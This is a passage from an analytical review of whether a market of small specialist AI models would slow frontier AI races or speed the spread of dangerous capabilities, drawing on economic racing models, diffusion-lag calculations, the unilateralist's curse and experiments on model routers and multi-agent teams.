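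| Less frontier investment | 4x | 2x | Year 6.0 | Year 9.0 | 3.0 years |
| More experimenters | 5x | 3x | Year 4.6 | Year 7.7 | 3.1 years |
| Both | 5x | 2x | Year 5.4 | Year 7.7 | 2.3 years |

Less frontier investment delays the capability's first appearance by a year but does not change when small developers get it, because that depends only on shared progress. More experimenters make both happen sooner. If both changes happen, the capability first appears about five months later than it otherwise would, and small developers get it about fifteen months sooner. Supporters who expect the market to slow the frontier and critics who expect it to spread dangerous capabilities could therefore both be right.

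A capability first arrives later whenever the product of shared progress (*s*) and investment growth (*g*) is below its original value of 12. If investment growth is 2x, shared progress would have to reach 6x to cancel the delay.

Slower investment growth may also slow shared progress, because frontier laboratories discover some of the methods that everyone later uses. If investment growth fell to 2x and shared progress fell to 3.5x, first arrival would move to year 6.4 and the small developer's date to year 9.9. This is the best case for a market as a safety measure, because it delays both dates.

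But in a successful market, small developers' budgets would grow, because they would be earning the money that customers used to pay the laboratories. If shared progress were 4x a year, a small firm that raised its spending 1.5x a year would reach the capability in year 6.9. A laboratory whose investment grew 2x a year would reach it less than a year earlier. A hobbyist with a constant budget would still not reach it until year 9.

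We can't tell from this how much a market would change either rate. The effect on investment is an economic question, but there is some evidence about how much of the progress in algorithms and data reaches small developers.

### How much progress small developers share

Secrecy could make the lag much longer. As Pilz and colleagues noted in 2023, OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms but almost none for GPT-4. Methods that laboratories keep private spread only through leaks, employees who change jobs, or independent discovery. In the extreme case, a small developer would gain only the 1.4x a year from better hardware and nothing from new algorithms. It would then take until about year 37 to reach a capability that the laboratory reached in year 5. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any steady rate of shared progress still leads to convergence on a meek measure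 in the long run, but for most decisions a 32-year lag is no different from a permanent one.

Secrecy seems to be less complete in practice. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025, and separated the effects of training compute, progress shared across the field, and methods particular to each developer. Shared progress alone cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. That is roughly threefold a year, close to the 2.8x in the meek-models papers.

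The same study found that, among smaller models, some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others, and all the major developers were more efficient than the small ones. At the frontier, training compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. Private methods therefore seem to matter most for improving cheap models, which are what small developers would build. An exceptionally skilled small team could beat the dates in the table, but an average one would probably be later.

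Even published methods may help large developers more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reran training with older and newer methods to find the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. At small scale they could account for less than 100-fold. Much of the rest seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with compute, above all the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the design it replaced at one level of loss, and 29 times at a lower level, which takes more compute to reach. Their training runs were small, so the figures for large models are extrapolations.

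Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured public progress directly at a small scale. They trained models with the best-known open recipe and the public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Because the two gains were mostly independent, they multiply to about 44x over six years, or 1.9x a year. With hardware progress of 1.4x a year, a small developer's effective compute would grow about 2.6x a year. If the laboratory's effective compute kept growing 12x a year, the small developer would reach the capability in about year 13, four years later than in the worked example.

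A thousand small teams could each find a useful adjustment and together add much less to shared progress than their separate results would suggest. Many of the improvements that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested gave less than a twofold gain, and the gains overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but combining the changes gave only 7.9-fold. Work on data looks more promising, because public datasets brought most of the gain that Patel and Han measured, and a team can test a better data filter on small models. Patel and Han suspect that such filtering helps large models less, so this kind of progress might favor small developers.

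*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up at the time. If most of the money in AI came from small models, more researchers might also look for methods that suit small models. Shared progress would then help small developers more than the laboratories, so dangerous capabilities would spread sooner, but the date they first appear would barely change.

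The formulas also assume steady growth, but recent progress has not been steady. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Under a fixed scaling law with steady growth, the yearly falls should get smaller. If the speed-up comes from private methods, the leading developer reaches a given capability sooner but small developers do not, so the lag grows. If the methods spread, both reach it sooner. OpenAI's loss record alone is not enough to tell which is happening.

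All these calculations assume that developers train their own models from scratch. A small developer who downloads an open-weight model, or trains on a stronger model's outputs, benefits from someone else's spending. That is one reason open-weight models lag by months rather than the four years in the worked example. Another is that the developers of the best open-weight models have large and growing budgets.

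### Threshold harms and contests

For some dangerous capabilities, most of the harm becomes possible once a model is good enough. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of reproducing a known software vulnerability and guiding a novice through key steps toward a biological weapon. Once a cheaper model can do such a task reliably, a better one may add little. These capabilities resemble a test with a maximum score, so small developers eventually get them if shared progress continues, however much the laboratories spend.

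Gundlach and colleagues found that large developers keep their advantage longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a five-step attack 59% of the time, while a model at 99% completes it 95% of the time. This difference may matter less to an attacker who can retry after every failure than to one who gets a single attempt before the defenders notice.

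A few dangerous capabilities might not appear at the frontier first. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, a specialist model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much compute to train as GPT-3. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. If a small developer can build a dangerous specialist model before any laboratory has a general model with the same capability, there may be no diffusion lag in which to prepare.

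Gundlach and colleagues use the term "governance window" for the period between a powerful capability's first arrival and its wide spread, when only a few large developers have it. Regulators can concentrate on those developers, who can work out safety procedures before everyone else catches up. But the window also lets a small group gather power. In the worked example, it lasts 4.0 years without the market and 2.3 years with both of the market's effects. Faster frontier investment would lengthen it. At 4x a year, the capability would first arrive in year 4.5 and the window would last 4.5 years. Gundlach and colleagues accept that this could justify heavy investment by a safety-minded organization, which is the opposite of what supporters of a small-model market recommend.

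Contests between attackers and defenders are different because success depends on how good the opponent is. In games, a standard formula gives each player a strength γ, and player *i* beats player *j* with probability

γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Strength can grow without limit, but the chance of beating a fixed opponent has a ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues use chess as an example. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a bigger computer has no real advantage over the phone when playing people, though it can still have an advantage when playing against the phone.

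Applied to computer security, the formula implies that an attacker on a fixed budget does far better against neglected systems than against a defender who uses frontier models. With the growth rates of the worked example, and strength rising with the square root of effective compute, the attacker in year 9 beats a system that nobody has improved since year 0 about 99.8% of the time, but beats the up-to-date defender less than 1% of the time. If frontier investment grows only 2x a year, the attacker's success rate against that defender rises to about 4%, because the defender's models are not as far ahead. The square root is an arbitrary choice, but any positive power gives the same pattern.

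Slowing the frontier therefore harms defenders who depend on frontier models, although it also slows attackers who use them. Hospitals with old equipment are closer to the system that nobody has improved. For the laboratories' lead to help them, their repairs must be finished before attackers' models are good enough to attack them.

Pilz and colleagues hope that large developers will use their lead to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Even when models stop improving much, a large developer can run more copies of them than a small one can. A lead may not help defenders in biology, where even an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a worse model. Attack and defense can also need different skills, as Fogelson and colleagues warn, so a single scale of strength may be misleading.

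Sometimes a developer needs only a slight lead to win the whole reward. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, a leading laboratory can win every time, even when small developers' models score almost as well. The laboratories could therefore keep much of their income and influence after small developers had reached the threshold for serious harm. Fogelson and colleagues exclude such positional rewards from their theorems because the rewards depend on several developers' performance at once.

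## Economic models of racing, investment and the number of developers

In several formal models of AI races, a race is less dangerous when developers lose less by coming second. This supports part of the claim that a market of small models would weaken races. But in most of these models, extra racers make the race more dangerous, so the market's effect depends heavily on whether a company that sells specialist models counts as another racer.

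### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

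A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill, and any of them can overtake the rest by dropping a few precautions.

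Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *se*, because the AI works with probability *s* whoever builds it, and the team gains *e* if the success is its own. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

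se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

The probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity and information | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| e = 1, teams know nothing | 50% | 80% |
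| e = 1, each knows its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| e = 1, each knows every capability | 67% | 83% |
| e = 0.5, teams know nothing | 0% | 60% |
| e = 0.5, each knows its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| e = 0.5, each knows every capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, but it takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead over the next team. If its lead in capability is Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

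Extra teams can lower the risk in one case, when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. It falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

### Specialist firms and the race

All the teams in the model want the same prize. A company that sells software for reading invoices is not trying to be first to general AI, so a thousand such companies need not raise *n*. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, model a winner-takes-all contest in which every entrant pays for its research whether or not it wins. They find that only the most competitive teams take part, which is another reason to expect few racers. A small-model market would add to the race mainly by making some specialist firms rich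 enough to join it.

The market could also lower enmity, *e*. If a router still sends customers to the second-best laboratory for the tasks it does well, that laboratory loses less by coming second. When teams know nothing about capabilities, enmity and the number of teams affect the risk only through their product. In the table, halving enmity among five teams lowers the risk from 80% to 60%. If the market then helps five more teams enter, the risk returns to 80%.

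Open-weight models and shared methods bring competing teams closer together, which lowers µ and raises the risk. They can also shrink the leader's lead, Δ. If Δ halves, the leader's safety level halves too, unless enmity falls by as much. Public rankings also add to the risk because they let each team see where it stands.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different conclusion about information from Armstrong and colleagues. In their model, two firms choose over time how quickly to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of what is safe. The firms find it harder to keep to a slow pace if each can hide new capabilities until it deploys them. The results probably differ because Armstrong and colleagues let teams choose only once, whereas these firms can watch each other and respond.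 The public judges that supporters want would therefore be more useful if laboratories can still change course after seeing the results.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence, from people playing a simplified race. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A market with constantly updated rankings would always have some firm behind, but this matters less if a firm that is behind in one specialty can support itself in another.

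Competition may increase what specialist firms spend on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models several firms that pay a provider for access to its language model and compete for customers. In this model, competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. That amount could still be too little for the public, because the industry's profit doesn't reflect harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers.

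*Racing to the Precipice* also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but a firm that finishes fifth can still release a system that helps someone attack a hospital.

### How much the prize matters

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assigns illustrative numbers to the prize. His model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. A laboratory that devotes more reaches the end sooner but has less time to learn how to make powerful systems safe. A catastrophe at one laboratory destroys the value of all the laboratories.

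Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan uses κ for the strength of this effect and sets it at 0.075 a month, so a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is a discount rate of 0.25% a month, and π is the prize's share of what the whole industry is worth at the end. With three laboratories and π at 50%, this comes to 8.3%. If one rule set the same pace for everybody, the figure would be only 0.25%, because somebody wins the prize however slowly they all go and the laboratories would count the whole danger instead of a third of it each.

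| | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to the end | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three laboratories | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four laboratories | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three, with κ halved | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Three, with no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario and chose κ so that three laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. The table therefore compares situations and does not forecast any of them. The reward for speed also matters less if AI is less dangerous to begin with. Removing it closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule when Gan starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, but only 69% when he starts from 25%. Both figures fall if he first makes each laboratory account for all the danger its own research adds.

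Quirke and colleagues left open whether a smaller reward for the best general model would outweigh customers' greater readiness to leave. Gan's formula multiplies the size of the prize (π) by the value of a head start (κ), so if a router market halved the prize but doubled the value of each month's lead, the race would continue unchanged. Gan treats easy switching as a reason for a lower κ, because a laboratory that arrives first can't be sure of keeping its customers. If he is right, the smaller prize and the easier switching would both slow the race, which would be a good argument for the market.

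By the same formula, if κ halved and Gan's other assumptions held, the industry would have to grow from three laboratories to seven to cancel that benefit and bring the pressure on each back to its original level. On these numbers, a market that made the race less decisive could add several laboratories and still have a slower race. This assumes that extra laboratories add no danger when everyone does the same share of research. If each laboratory brings its own danger, total risk rises with every entrant in the cases Gan calculated.

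In this model, if all the laboratories published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Delaying publication would give the publisher back some of its head start. But immediate publication would also nearly eliminate the diffusion lag, and Gan does not model misuse by people who read the findings.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each firm expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it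 may as well try to win.

In this model, a firm with fewer resources always reaches AGI later, but in a market with few firms, extra resources can make the result safer because a firm can spend on both speed and safety. A small-model market that took revenue from three large laboratories might therefore delay the first dangerous system but also make that system more dangerous.

### One project or several

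Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares several Western projects with a single merged one. A merger would probably reduce racing within the West, though perhaps not by much, since regulation could also restrain separate projects. Competing projects have reasons to scrutinize one another's systems and publish safety research. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer. The independent judges in a small-model market could help customers identify them.

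It is unclear how merging AI projects would affect racing with China. A merged project would have more computing power, and a longer lead would let it slow down at a dangerous moment, but China might respond by merging its own projects. The same reasoning counts against a market of small models if it shortens the leader's lead, because a laboratory with a rival three months behind can't pause for six months without losing its lead.

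Forethought tentatively thinks that merging AI projects into one would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power. One safeguard it considers is to let many companies adapt the single project's models and compete to sell them. This would create a market of small models built on one shared base, and it would give more people access to advanced AI. But Forethought points out that the project could withdraw this arrangement, whereas separate projects have to keep selling to survive. Specialist firms therefore do little to limit a base-model supplier's power unless they can switch to another supplier.

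### The unilateralist's curse

Racing models deal mainly with the first developer to reach a capability. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) is more useful for understanding what happens once many people have it. The paper considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All the members mean well, but each may misjudge the action, and it happens if just one of them overestimates its value. For example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia in 1859. One landowner, Thomas Austin, released some, thinking a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

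If each of *n* people makes the mistake with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 1%, the chance is 4.9% for 5 holders of a capability and 99.3% for 500. The same formula applies to deliberate misuse if *p* is the chance that a given holder misuses the capability.

Well-meaning people can correct for the curse by being more cautious when many others could also act. In one example, Bostrom and colleagues measure an action's value in units of the typical error in judging it. Each person should then act only if the value seems to be above 0.54 when two people could act, and above 1 when four could. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that the curse is therefore not a flaw in all independent action. This is a fair point about laboratories deciding whether to release a model, but this correction offers no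 protection against a criminal, who isn't trying to serve the common good.

The assumption of independence also matters. Suppose all 500 holders use specialists adapted from one base model, whose safeguards have an even chance of working for everyone or failing for everyone. If they work, nobody can misuse the models. If they fail, each holder has a 2% chance of doing so. Each holder's overall chance of misuse is still 1%, but the chance of at least one misuse falls from 99.3% to 50%. The expected number of misusers is 5 in both cases, but with the shared base it is about ten when the safeguards fail and zero when they work. With only 5 holders, the shared base barely changes the chance of at least one misuse, which is 4.8% instead of 4.9%.

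Some of the new holders may be defenders. If software owners used the same models to repair their programs and so stopped 90% of attacks, the chance that at least one of the 500 holders causes harm would fall to 39%. They would have to stop 99% of attacks to lower that chance to 4.9%, the same as with 5 holders and no defense. That may be possible for well-maintained software, where one repair can protect every user who installs it. It is much harder for old hospital equipment, or for a biological weapon with no known treatment.

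*p* would probably change too. The first five holders may be large companies with security staff and reputations to protect, while the next 495 include people nobody has checked. But many of those 495 may be small software firms with no interest in attacking anyone.

The curse can also work in reverse, when any one person can prevent an action. For example, an attack might require three specialist models, each from a different supplier, when only 1% of suppliers would knowingly help. The attacker's chance of finding a willing supplier for all three is one in a million if each kind of specialist has one supplier, and 98% if each kind has 500 independent suppliers. A large market therefore removes much of the protection that comes from suppliers' refusals, even if nearly all suppliers are careful. Suppliers may also not recognize their part of the attack as harmful.

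### Fixed costs and who pays for the frontier

A laboratory pays to train a model once, however many customers use it, so the training cost per job falls as sales grow. This favors large sellers. Suppose two models each earn 50 cents above running costs on every job. A general model that cost $1 billion to train must do two billion jobs to recover that cost, while a specialist that cost $100,000 must do only 200,000 jobs. Unlike the specialist, though, the general model can spread its training cost over many kinds of work.

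Korinek and Vipra (2024) find in *Concentrating Intelligence* that these economies of scale and scope may eventually concentrate the market, though competition was fierce when they wrote. GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023, but by November 2024 sixteen laboratories had passed its original version. OpenAI had cut the cost of producing text by 92% in under 20 months. Many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models, as happens when sellers of near-identical products keep undercutting one another.

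At such prices, customers pay almost nothing toward the next training run. Korinek and Vipra attribute the continued investment to the very large rewards companies expect later. If they are right, small models could take many of today's sales without slowing frontier development much. They would slow it more if investors also expected small models to take most of the future market.

*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) shows how a cheap substitute divides a market. A leader sells a model of quality *q* at price *p*, and a customer who places weight *s* on quality gets a benefit of *sq* − *p*. A competitor pays to distill a cheaper model from the leader's and sells it to customers who care less about quality.

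In one of their examples, the leader's model has quality 1 and price 0.6, the competitor's has quality 0.5 and price 0.15, and *s* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Of 100 potential customers, the leader alone would serve 40 and earn 24. After the competitor arrives, the leader keeps 10 customers and earns 6, plus whatever the competitor pays for training data. The leader could respond by training its own small model with the same quality and price as the competitor's. If customers prefer the leader when two offers are equal, the leader takes the competitor's 60 customers and earns 14 after a release cost of 1.

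The laboratory in this example starts selling small models but still earns much less than it did alone. Sen and colleagues hold the quality of the leader's main model fixed, so they do not show whether the leader would spend less on its next one. They find that distillation can benefit users by giving them a better cheap model.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives a reason to expect less investment. During the period it covers, the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones roughly halved. By its calculations, this narrowing would raise the share of users who choose the outside option from 19% to 39% and double the rate at which a closed model comes under pressure from newer ones. Society would still gain from a better model, but its developer would keep less of the gain. A shorter commercial life can also lead a laboratory to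 release replacements faster, if each one still earns back its cost.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. It finds that cheap models currently put pressure mainly on competing laboratories' models and less on the services around them. A laboratory that also sells those services could therefore keep more of its income. Market data would be needed to show whether laboratories have cut their spending.

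### When small models raise demand for large ones

Cheap models can also increase frontier laboratories' sales. Suppose a code review by a frontier model costs $100. If small models do the routine reading for $5, the frontier model only plans the work and checks the results, for $20. The laboratory then earns a fifth as much per review, but the review costs a quarter as much, so more companies may order one. The laboratory's revenue rises if the number of reviews grows more than fivefold, which requires each 1% fall in price to bring roughly 1.2% more orders. That is plausible for software owners who review little of their code today, but unlikely for those who already review all of it.

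Laboratories can also earn money by licensing models for other firms to adapt. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) presents an economic model in which a supplier may withhold some of the details that help a customer adapt its AI model, because those details also make a competing model easier to use. A rule requiring full openness can backfire, because the supplier may give up on keeping the customer and charge a higher fee while it can. Forcing laboratories to help specialist firms might therefore make specialists more expensive, at least for a time.

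Laboratories may instead leave the cheap tasks to others and concentrate on what small models can't do. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who divide their investment among several skills and try to beat their rivals in head-to-head comparisons. In this model, developers with similar methods tend to build similar models. But when each of two developers gets four times as much from investing in its own field as its rival would, one possible outcome is that both invest only in their own fields.

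Their data from two services, LM Arena and OpenRouter, partly fit this picture. Developers improved most in the areas where they were behind, which made the top of the ranking more crowded, but they kept some of their own strengths. Usage also spread across more developers. Many close rivals may race harder than a few distant ones, so the crowding is not quite what supporters of the market want. But the spread of usage suggests that a developer can find customers without being the best at everything.

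The laboratories' advantage is probably largest in abilities with no natural ceiling, such as the length of the task a model can finish unaided. Fogelson and colleagues expect the laboratories' lead in these abilities to keep growing. If specialists took over short, easily checked work, the laboratories would have more reason to invest in models that can work independently for long periods. Some of the most worrying capabilities require this, such as planning and carrying out an attack over weeks. Total frontier spending could then fall without delaying the first system capable of such an attack.

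Small developers can also affect the frontier through what they publish. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models how records are broken in fields where many people try to improve on the best result. When everyone can see the best existing solution, many people can make small improvements to it. When its owner hides it, others need a larger, rarer improvement to beat it. Open fields should therefore set records faster, other things being equal. This is a reason to think the extra experimenters in a small-model market would speed up shared progress if they published what they found.

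## Experiments on combining models

The economic models leave out the possibility, which underlies the patchwork hypothesis, that several models together can do what none can do alone. If small models can do this, small developers would reach a dangerous capability sooner, and if frontier models also gain from working in groups, the capability might also appear for the first time sooner. In experiments, the gains from combining models range from very large to negative, depending on the task, the computing power allowed and whether there is a way to recognize a right answer.

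### Ways of combining models

In the simplest method, a router picks one model for each task, and only that model runs. This uses little compute, but the router has to choose before any model has attempted the task.

In a cascade, also called escalation, a larger model runs only when a cheaper one's answer looks doubtful. vLLM is an open-source project for running AI models, and its *Micro-Agent* (2026) explains how its router does this. The router can estimate confidence from the probabilities the smaller model assigned to its own words, or have a model verify the answer. If a small model costs 5 cents a request, a large one costs $1, and one request in five escalates, the average cost is 25 cents a request.

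Other methods run several models on every request. In voting, the most common answer wins. This works for a number or a multiple-choice letter but not for a program, since two correct programs rarely match word for word. A judge can instead select one of the answers. In synthesis, a model reads all the answers and writes a new one, which can combine the good parts of two incomplete reports. The result depends heavily on the model that writes it.

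A system can also divide a task among several models. A planner splits the work, other models do the parts, and one of them checks or assembles the results. Unlike a router, such a system can produce an answer that none of its models would have reached alone.

vLLM's router can do all of this behind a single model name. The customer sends an ordinary request and gets an ordinary reply, while the router may have called five models and a judge. vLLM keeps a record of these calls for the operator, but an outside tester who has only the model's name may not know that a team produced the answer.

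### Chains, votes and repeated attempts

Errors add up quickly in a long task. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time and any failure ruins the whole task, the task succeeds 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A checker that catches nine errors in ten, in time for the system to fix them, cuts the failure rate per step to 0.1% and raises the task's success rate to 90%. Splitting the task among specialist models helps only if they make fewer errors or catch more of them.

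On yes-or-no questions, voting helps only if the models are usually right and make different mistakes, as Condorcet's theorem requires. A majority vote of three independent models is right 89.6% of the time if each model is right 80% of the time, but only 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. When a question has many possible answers, models that are usually wrong can still do well as a group if their wrong answers are scattered.

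Repeated attempts can rescue a weak model. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, twenty attempts contain at least one correct answer 88% of the time. But somebody has to find it among the wrong ones. Suppose a judge marks each answer as acceptable or not, and the system picks at random among those it accepts:

| Judge | Correct final answer |
|---|---|
| No judge, random choice | 10% |
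| Accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones | 49% |
| Accepts 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones | 80% |
| Makes no mistakes | 88% |

Half of the answers the second judge accepts are wrong, even though it sounds accurate, because wrong answers outnumber right ones nine to one. For some software attacks, a program can act as an almost perfect judge by testing whether the attack works. There is no such quick test for a proposed change to a biological virus, so repeated attempts should help a weak model much less there.

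The attempts also have to be independent. If a model scores 10% because it always solves the same tenth of the problems and never the rest, twenty attempts are no better than one.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. One dataset contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

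Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more in their errors. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As small models improve, a group of them may therefore lose some of the variety that made it useful.

These figures compare the wrong answers two models give, and don't measure how often both are wrong on the same question. But agreement on a wrong answer still hurts a vote. If two of three models are wrong but give different answers, the vote is a three-way tie and a judge can still choose the right answer. If the two give the same wrong answer, they outvote the correct model.

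The study also tested models as judges by using one model's answers as the answer key for others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers wrong when its own were wrong. A market that relied on such judges might fail to identify its best specialists.

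In a simulation of hiring, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model picked at random. If 20 firms had chosen independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. In the simulation, about 20% received none, which is what five or six independent firms would produce. Some of the agreement between models is legitimate, because some applicants are unsuitable for the job, but the models' rankings were evidently not independent.

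Copies of one model can be even more alike. In *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), eleven AI agents played a repeated game in which each chose one of two sides and the less crowded side won. Some agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others ran a smaller model from the same family. A single Pro agent had a small and uncertain advantage, but when six of the eleven were Pro, those six did worse than the rest because they tended to move together. This was a small pilot with one pair of models, but it suggests that copies of a model may all start in the same place when told to spread out and search a large program.

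### Mixing models or repeating one

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) had a model synthesize sets of answers, and found that the results were consistently better when the answers came from several models than when the same number came from one. But *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that synthesizing repeated answers from a single good model, a method it called Self-MoA, often worked better than mixing models.

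*When Agents Disagree* (2026) offers an explanation. Variety among models helps only when the step that combines their answers is good enough, and neither study varied the quality of that step.

Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and repeats its mistakes, so further attempts add nothing. A mixed group consists of this model and two others that are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. At least one of the three is right 96.8% of the time, but a random choice among their answers is right only 66.7% of the time. Suppose a judge can identify a right answer, if there is one, on some share of questions and picks at random on the rest. That share must exceed about 44% for the mixed group to beat the best model alone.

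A market of small models therefore needs good judges even more than it needs many models. With a poor judge, a group of cheap, varied specialists could do worse than one of them working alone.

### How well routers choose

The largest comparison of routers is *LLMRouterBench*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026). In one part of it, they tested 20 small models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, programming and logic. Different models led in different areas, as supporters of specialist models would expect.

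*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores:

| Way of choosing a model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random for each question | 48.8% |
| The best single model for everything | 68.0% |
| The best router tested | 71.9% |
| The best model for each set of questions, chosen in hindsight | 73.1% |
| A correct model for each question whenever one exists | 91.6% |

The best router scored about four percentage points higher than the best single model, but another router, RouterDC, scored 61.3%, which was lower than that model. The best router scored slightly lower than one would get by choosing, in hindsight, the best single model for each set of questions. It may have learned little more than which model is good at mathematics and which at programming.

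Luck probably explains part of the much larger improvement in the last row of the table. If twenty models guess independently at a question with four options, at least one is right 99.7% of the time, and a perfect router would always pick that model. No real router could predict which guess would be right.

Routers do worst on questions that few models can answer, where a specialist would be most valuable. On 410 questions that at most three of the twenty models got right, the best router was right 24.6% of the time, compared with at most 15% for a random choice. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that many reached a similar limit, well below a perfect router. More training data, larger text encoders and fuller training added only 1.24 points on average. The study suggests letting the router see part of an attempt before it decides, which would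 make it more like escalation.

Li and colleagues also tested 13 leading models with very different prices. Several recent routing methods, including OpenRouter's commercial router, did not beat the best single model or reliably save money at the same accuracy. Quirke and colleagues imagine a router that chooses among thousands of models, but in Li and colleagues' tests each additional model helped less, and a few carefully chosen models could do much better than a large collection.

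A router that picks one model can't by itself create a capability that none of its models has, which is fairly reassuring about dangerous capabilities. It can make existing capabilities cheaper and easier to find, so it may shorten the diffusion lag. A team of models can, at least in principle, create a capability that no single member has.

### Teams with the same computing budget

A team of models usually costs more to run than one model, so a fair comparison should give the single model a similar budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did this across 260 combinations of model, task and team design. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept the instructions, tools and maximum number of reasoning rounds the same. In some teams a coordinator directed the other agents, in some the agents discussed the task as equals,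 and hybrid teams did both. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their outputs.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Design of the best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Coordinator |
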